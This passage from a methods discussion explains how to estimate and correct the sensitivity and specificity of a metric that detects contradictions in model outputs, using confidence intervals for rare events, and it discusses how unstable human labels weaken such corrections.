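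Sensitivity is hard to measure when contradictions are rare. If 2% of pairs are contradictions, a random sample of 1,000 pairs will contain about 20. If the metric catches 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.92. A second metric can help by suggesting pairs to label that the first didn't flag, since it will probably miss different contradictions. Planted contradictions are easier to collect, but they only help if they resemble the ones the model produces.

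An error in the sensitivity estimate has a limited effect on a low corrected rate. If Model A's flagged rate and specificity stay the same but its true sensitivity is 0.60, not 0.80, the corrected rate rises from 2.0% to 2.7%. A five-point error in specificity changed Model B's rate from 2% to 8.5%. Evaluators should therefore spend most of their effort on compatible pairs, which are plentiful.

Unstable human labels are a more serious objection because every correction described here treats those labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. More raters and an "uncertain" label help when people disagree about only some of the pairs. If trained raters still disagree about most of the pairs that matter, the evaluator should rewrite the definition or the questions, because a better judge won't solve the problem.
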